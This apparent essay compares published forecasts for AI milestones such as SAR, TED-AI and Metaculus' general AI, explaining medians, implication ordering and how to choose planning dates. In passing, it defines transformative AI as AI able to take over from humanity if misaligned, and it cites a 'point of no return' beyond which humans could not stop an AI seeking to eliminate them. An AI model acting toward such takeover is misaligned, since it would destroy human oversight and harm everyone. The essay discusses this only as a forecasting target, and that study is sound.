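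Mowshowitz is less confident than the authors, putting SAR in 2027 at "under 50%", though not far under. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. This suggests a median sometime in 2028. A forecaster who gives SAR a 55% chance of arriving in 2027 disagrees very little with one who gives it 45%, even though only the first can say it will "likely" arrive that year.

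### Which event a headline means

The title of the November update predicts that the "intelligence explosion" will probably happen in 2027, but the underlying forecast is for SAR, an AI that can take over AI research. The group's TED-AI forecast for the same period is much less certain. Davidson's toy model gives a date for superintelligence, about a year away, but only if AI can improve its own software fast enough without needing more hardware. The group worked backwards from that date to put SAR in 2027.

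Earlier updates used "AGI" to mean TED-AI. A newspaper could correctly have reported Kokotajlo's April forecast as either automated coding in mid-2028 or AGI around mid-2029. After the press confusion of January 2026, readers could easily mistake the difference between those dates for a change of mind.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with reality and found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone about 65% as fast as they had predicted. If the rest of the scenario slowed by the same factor, the takeoff would start with full automation of coding in late 2027 and end with superintelligence in mid-2029, so a headline could date "the takeoff" to either year.

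Mowshowitz worries that some readers of the November forecasts now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He considers it possible but not the baseline.

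## When two median dates can be compared

The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, while the Metaculus community's median for general AI is November 2030. The two groups may disagree about how fast AI is improving. But the automated researcher doesn't have to assemble a model car, and its date assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so the groups might also expect much the same future. A reader can often tell which by taking four steps:

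1. Write each forecast as an event, a condition, a statistic, a group of forecasters and the date they made it.
2. Ask whether one event implies the other.
3. Convert both forecasts to probabilities by the same year, if the published distributions allow it.
4. Treat only the remaining difference as disagreement.

### Filling in the entries

Forecasters often don't say whether a date is a median or some other statistic. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) more than seven months after publication to explain that 2027 was a mode, not a median. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities including matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. "Expected" could mean a 51% chance or a 90% one. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*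 defines the predicted event more precisely, then explains why its author is sceptical.

A warning about a near-term disaster doesn't necessarily imply an early median either. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Someone could believe that and still have a median date for superintelligence several years away.

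The date of a forecast can matter more than who made it. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that their timelines had hardly changed, but less than three months later Lifland moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) from about 2030 to 2027. The Metaculus community had already moved its medians by then. Between 26 July and 26 October, they went from August 2028 to September 2027 for weakly general AI and from October 2032 to November 2030 for general AI. METR had not yet published its report on Anthropic, so GPT-6 Astra's September results or a change in who was forecasting probably caused the shift.

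Knowing who made two forecasts with similar dates helps a reader judge whether they are independent. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explains in *My AI Opinions* that his own forecasts mostly defer to the AI Futures Project, and that he sides with Lifland's later numbers over Kokotajlo's. Agreement between Alexander and Lifland is therefore weak evidence that either is right. Alexander probably wrote before November, and if so, his 2034 median may also be out of date, because the Lifland median he relied on has since moved.

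The table gives recent forecasts in this form. Dates in brackets are quartiles.

| Forecasters | Event | Condition | Median or probability | Date made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus community | Weakly general AI: one system passes four tests, including a Turing test and an Atari game | none | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | 26 October 2026 |
| Metaculus community | General AI: one system passes four harder tests, one of them robotic | none | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) | 26 October 2026 |
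| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost | it happens before 2100 | 2050 (2039 to 2065) | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts' surveyed researchers | HLMI: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | nothing seriously disrupts science | 2042 | December 2024 |
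| AI Impacts' surveyed researchers | Full automation of labour: the same for every occupation | none stated | 2098 | December 2024 |
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR: a company would sooner rely wholly on automated researchers than on the best humans without AI | no substantial deliberate slowdown | likely in 2027 | 10 November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI: AI at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | no substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 | 10 November 2026 |
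| Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* | AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | none stated | 2034 (2027 to 2045) | 2026 |

None of these dates is for superintelligence itself. The lower quartile for weakly general AI is a month earlier than the October copy. This may not be a mistake, because Metaculus can backdate the event and some forecasters may expect it to choose a system that already exists.

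### Ordering by implication

Event A implies event B if, in every possible future, B has happened by any date by which A has happened. In the AI Futures Project's terms, superintelligence implies TED-AI, because AI that greatly exceeds top experts also matches them. If F is the probability that an event has happened by date t, then

F_TED-AI(t) ≥ F_superintelligence(t) for every t

The TED-AI curve must reach 50% no later than the superintelligence curve, so a coherent forecaster cannot give superintelligence an earlier median date than TED-AI. The same holds for the 10% and 90% dates. This order isn't guaranteed for two events that only tend to come in a certain order. Many people expect good robots soon after TED-AI because TED-AI could help design them, but that is a prediction about the world and could be wrong.

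The rule can also expose errors in dates calculated by combining forecasts. By late October, Metaculus forecasters expected superintelligence 28.1 months after weakly general AI. Adding that median gap to the median date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the community's date for general AI. Superintelligence as that question defines it implies general AI, apart from delays in testing, so it should not have the earlier date. AI Impacts' respondents break the rule by a much wider margin, placing HLMI 56 years before full automation of labour.

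When a harder event implies an easier one, a reader can sometimes detect a disagreement between two people who each forecast only one of them. Suppose the first person's median date for the harder event is earlier than the second person's for the easier event. The first person's median for the easier event must be at least as early as their median for the harder one, so the two disagree about the easier event. If the harder event has the later date, they may agree completely.

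TED-AI, for example, would also meet Alexander's milestone. Lifland and colleagues describe TED-AI as able to automate all white-collar work, which would include 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Someone who gives TED-AI at least a 35% chance before 2028 must therefore give Alexander's milestone at least 35% too. Alexander gave it 25% by 2027, at least ten percentage points lower than that person would, even if he meant the end of that year.

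However, he did not assume that nobody slows down. A 29% chance of a slowdown that rules out TED-AI before 2028 would reduce 35% to 25%, so this difference alone could account for the lower end of the range. Reducing 65% to 25% would require a 62% chance of such a slowdown. Newer evidence is a better explanation for the upper end, because Lifland and colleagues had read METR's report and Alexander probably had not.

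Implication is a less reliable guide to which date should come first when one of the events requires people to recognize it. If HLMI existed, machines would almost certainly meet the expert panel's technical standard, but most panelists would still have to notice and agree. A forecaster who expects them to be slow could give HLMI an earlier date without contradiction.

### The expert panel and Scott Alexander

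The panel's median is 2050 and Alexander's is 2034. The two events are similar enough to compare because both concern non-physical work, but Alexander's is easier to reach. AI that outperformed nearly all professionals in every such occupation could presumably do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, though this isn't guaranteed, because the panel's definition leaves up to a tenth of each occupation's tasks to people. Some of the 16-year gap should therefore remain even if the forecasters agreed about AI progress.

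Without the condition that AGI arrives before 2100, the panel's median is about 2057, so the gap grows from 16 years to 23.

The best year for comparing probabilities is 2039, because the panel's figure for that year comes from a published quartile and needs no interpolation. A straight line between Alexander's 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 gives 61% by 2039, 41 percentage points higher than the panel's unconditional 20%.

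Alexander's other forecasts show how much of the 41 points his easier definition can explain. In *My AI Opinions* he also estimates the time from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than one year, 50% less than four and 75% less than ten. If the length of this gap doesn't depend on when it starts, his figures imply about a 40% chance that the second kind of AI arrives by 2039. If a later start always means a longer gap, they imply about 51%.

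The panel's event is harder to achieve than Alexander's first milestone and in most respects easier than his second. Alexander would therefore probably give it a 40% to 61% chance of happening by 2039, at least twice the panel's estimate.

These bounds are rough. Alexander allows a different AI for each field, whereas the panel forecast a single commercial system with a cost limit. His 90% of fields could also omit an occupation that the panel requires. But these differences could explain the whole gap only if, in half of the futures with AI smarter than the top geniuses, most panelists were still unconvinced that AGI exists. Half seems far too many, so most of the remaining gap of 20 points or more is probably a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Since Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, the panel is largely disagreeing with that group's models.

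### TED-AI and the Metaculus question on general AI

People call both of these events AGI, but neither implies the other. TED-AI covers only cognitive tasks, so it could exist before any robot can assemble a model car. It might also fail the two-hour Turing test, because it only has to do "virtually all" cognitive tasks, and impersonating a human could be an exception. A system could also pass all four Metaculus tests and still be much worse than top experts at law, medicine or research.

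Converting the forecasts to a common year doesn't make them comparable. The Metaculus community gives general AI slightly less than a 25% chance of arriving before 2028, and Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance. One person could hold both views without contradiction, perhaps because they expect robotics to lag by a few years. Someone else could consistently expect general AI to come first. Neither has to arrive first, so forecasters who agree completely could still give dates for the two that differ by any amount in either direction.

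The forecasts also differ in when they were made and what they assume. The Metaculus community's figures are from ten days before METR's report and don't assume that nobody slows down. Updating the figures and matching the conditions would be worthwhile if the two forecasts were about comparable events, but they aren't. To get comparable dates, somebody would have to ask Metaculus forecasters about TED-AI, or ask Lifland and colleagues when the Metaculus question will resolve.

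### Checkable events and important events

Fewer pairs of dates would need this treatment if more forecasters used the same precise event. But the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that the events easiest to check are the right ones to forecast. He considers the fairly precise question of when AI could replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs. The answer depends heavily on the last 1%, which people may keep because of legal responsibility or personal relationships. A forecaster would have to think hard about these jobs even though they hardly affect how AI changes the world.

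Ord prefers to forecast "transformative AI", such as AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, has made half of people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the rate of technological progress. His median date for it is 2038. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers below can sensibly plan for the cloud and pack ropes, but none of them will be able to say exactly when they entered it.

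One reader replied that Ord's examples are vague and differ from one another, and that people could argue for years about whether AI is able to take over. Ord agreed that the examples are vague and could happen at different times, but he knew of no precise definition that served the same purpose. If he forecast a checkable event instead, he would also have to forecast how its date relates to the deadline for making AI safe.

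Checkable criteria can also be too easy to meet. Another Metaculus question asks when an AI could build a programming system that writes, from scratch, software for transcribing speech. The background text presents this as a step towards AI that improves itself. Commenters have argued that existing coding models already qualify, because they can combine public data with a standard design without any new ideas about AI. Some of the most important events are also dangerous to test. If a question resolves only when AI can do the work of the best AI researchers, the warning may come too late to act on.

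Still, Ord's vagueness becomes a bigger problem as the event gets closer. His 80% interval for transformative AI runs from three years to a hundred, so a two-year disagreement about when it arrived would matter little to him. The same disagreement would make a forecast for 2027 almost impossible to score. Vague events like Ord's are better for deciding what to do, but precise ones make it easier to find out who forecasts well.

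### Replacing the median

Ord also objects to the median itself. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for TED-AI was 2028, his median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divided this distribution by American presidential terms and found 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of Kokotajlo's probability. Ord thinks "no idea when it will happen" understates what Kokotajlo knows but misleads people less than "four years", which most would take to mean between three and five.

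Forecasts are much easier to compare when they give the whole distribution instead of only the median, but a distribution is hard to use in conversation. One reader of Ord's essay suggested giving the median with its quartiles, as American universities do for the test scores of the students they admit. Another thought three numbers would confuse more than 90% of the people he knew. Ord suggests telling the public that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. This avoids percentages but leaves out the chance of a much later arrival.

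Another proposal is to keep a single headline date but make it earlier than the median. Colbourn (2022), in *AGI x-risk timelines*, argued that it should be the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, because preparations for something that could end humanity should be ready by then. Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, put the 10% date in 2026 and treated it as the deadline for a global treaty banning superintelligent AI.

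The case for planning around an early date is strong when preparing too late would cost far more than preparing too early. Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L if AI arrives before some date. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of arrival by then exceeds C/L. This threshold is 1% for a precaution that costs a hundredth of the loss and 30% for one that costs 30% of it. The 10% date, by which a forecast gives AI a 10% chance of arriving, is therefore the right one only for precautions that cost about a tenth of what they might save. A treaty and a company's security budget have different costs and should have different thresholds.

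Similar 10% dates can also hide disagreement about later dates. In Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August 2026 forecasts of when an Automated Coder would arrive, the 10% dates were only five months apart, but the medians were 26 months apart and the 90% dates 40 years apart. Someone preparing for an early arrival could have ignored the difference between the forecasts, but it mattered to anyone wondering whether a ten-year project would be finished in time.

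In a group forecast, a few people can determine the 10% date. If one forecaster in ten is certain that AGI will arrive next year, the group's average probability reaches 10% next year even if the other nine think AGI is impossible. Using a different percentile also doesn't solve the problem of definitions. A critic of Colbourn's argument objected that a system could pass the Metaculus tests without being dangerous. Colbourn replied that such a system could automate AI research and so lead to superintelligence. That may be right, but it is a further forecast that the 10% date doesn't include.

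### Capability, use and the decision at hand

Alexander's forecasts separate what AI can do from what people use it for. He defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs, and AI has so far spread faster. AI could also help with its own adoption by doing the work of the IT department a company would otherwise have to hire. Regulation is his main reason for expecting a longer gap, although he estimates it has delayed even Waymo's self-driving cars by only about five years.

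A commenter combined the two forecasts by multiplying a 25% chance that the capability arrives by 2027 and a 25% chance that the gap is under three years. The result is a one-in-sixteen chance that AI does half of knowledge work by 2030. This assumes that arrival and adoption speed are independent. If early arrival always went with fast adoption, the chance could be as high as 25%. Even if they are independent, one in sixteen is a little low, because the capability could also arrive in 2028 and spread in a year.

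Alexander expects that AI will probably surpass the top geniuses before ordinary human-level AI has finished spreading. His median is four years for the first gap and ten for the second. Comparing the medians doesn't prove this order, but his full answers support it. If the two gaps are independent, AI surpasses the geniuses first in roughly two thirds of cases. Someone could therefore see little change in the job market and conclude that superintelligence is far away when it already exists.

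The choice of event therefore depends on the decision. A labour ministry planning for unemployment should care most about when AI does the work, which Alexander's figures put well into the 2040s or later. People working on AI safety need to know the date by which their work has to be ready. Alexander calls the relevant event the "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that this point comes less than three years after AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

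Ord considers whether to write another book. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He doesn't use his median of 2038 in this calculation. A reply to his essay argued that most people should still concentrate on early arrival, because those futures are more dangerous and work done now can do more to change them. So two people with the same probabilities could reasonably make different plans.

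Often nobody has published a forecast of the event that matters for a decision. A reader can then estimate limits on its probability from one forecaster's probabilities for two other events. The upper limit is the probability of an event that must happen if this one does, and the lower limit is the probability of an event that can't happen unless this one does.

AI forecasting systems could make this unnecessary. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander explains that they will answer whatever a user asks, so a reader could request dates for several events on the same day and under the same assumptions. But a question such as "When will AI be able to do this if nobody slows down?" is conditional, and the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that these systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that the systems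 were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.
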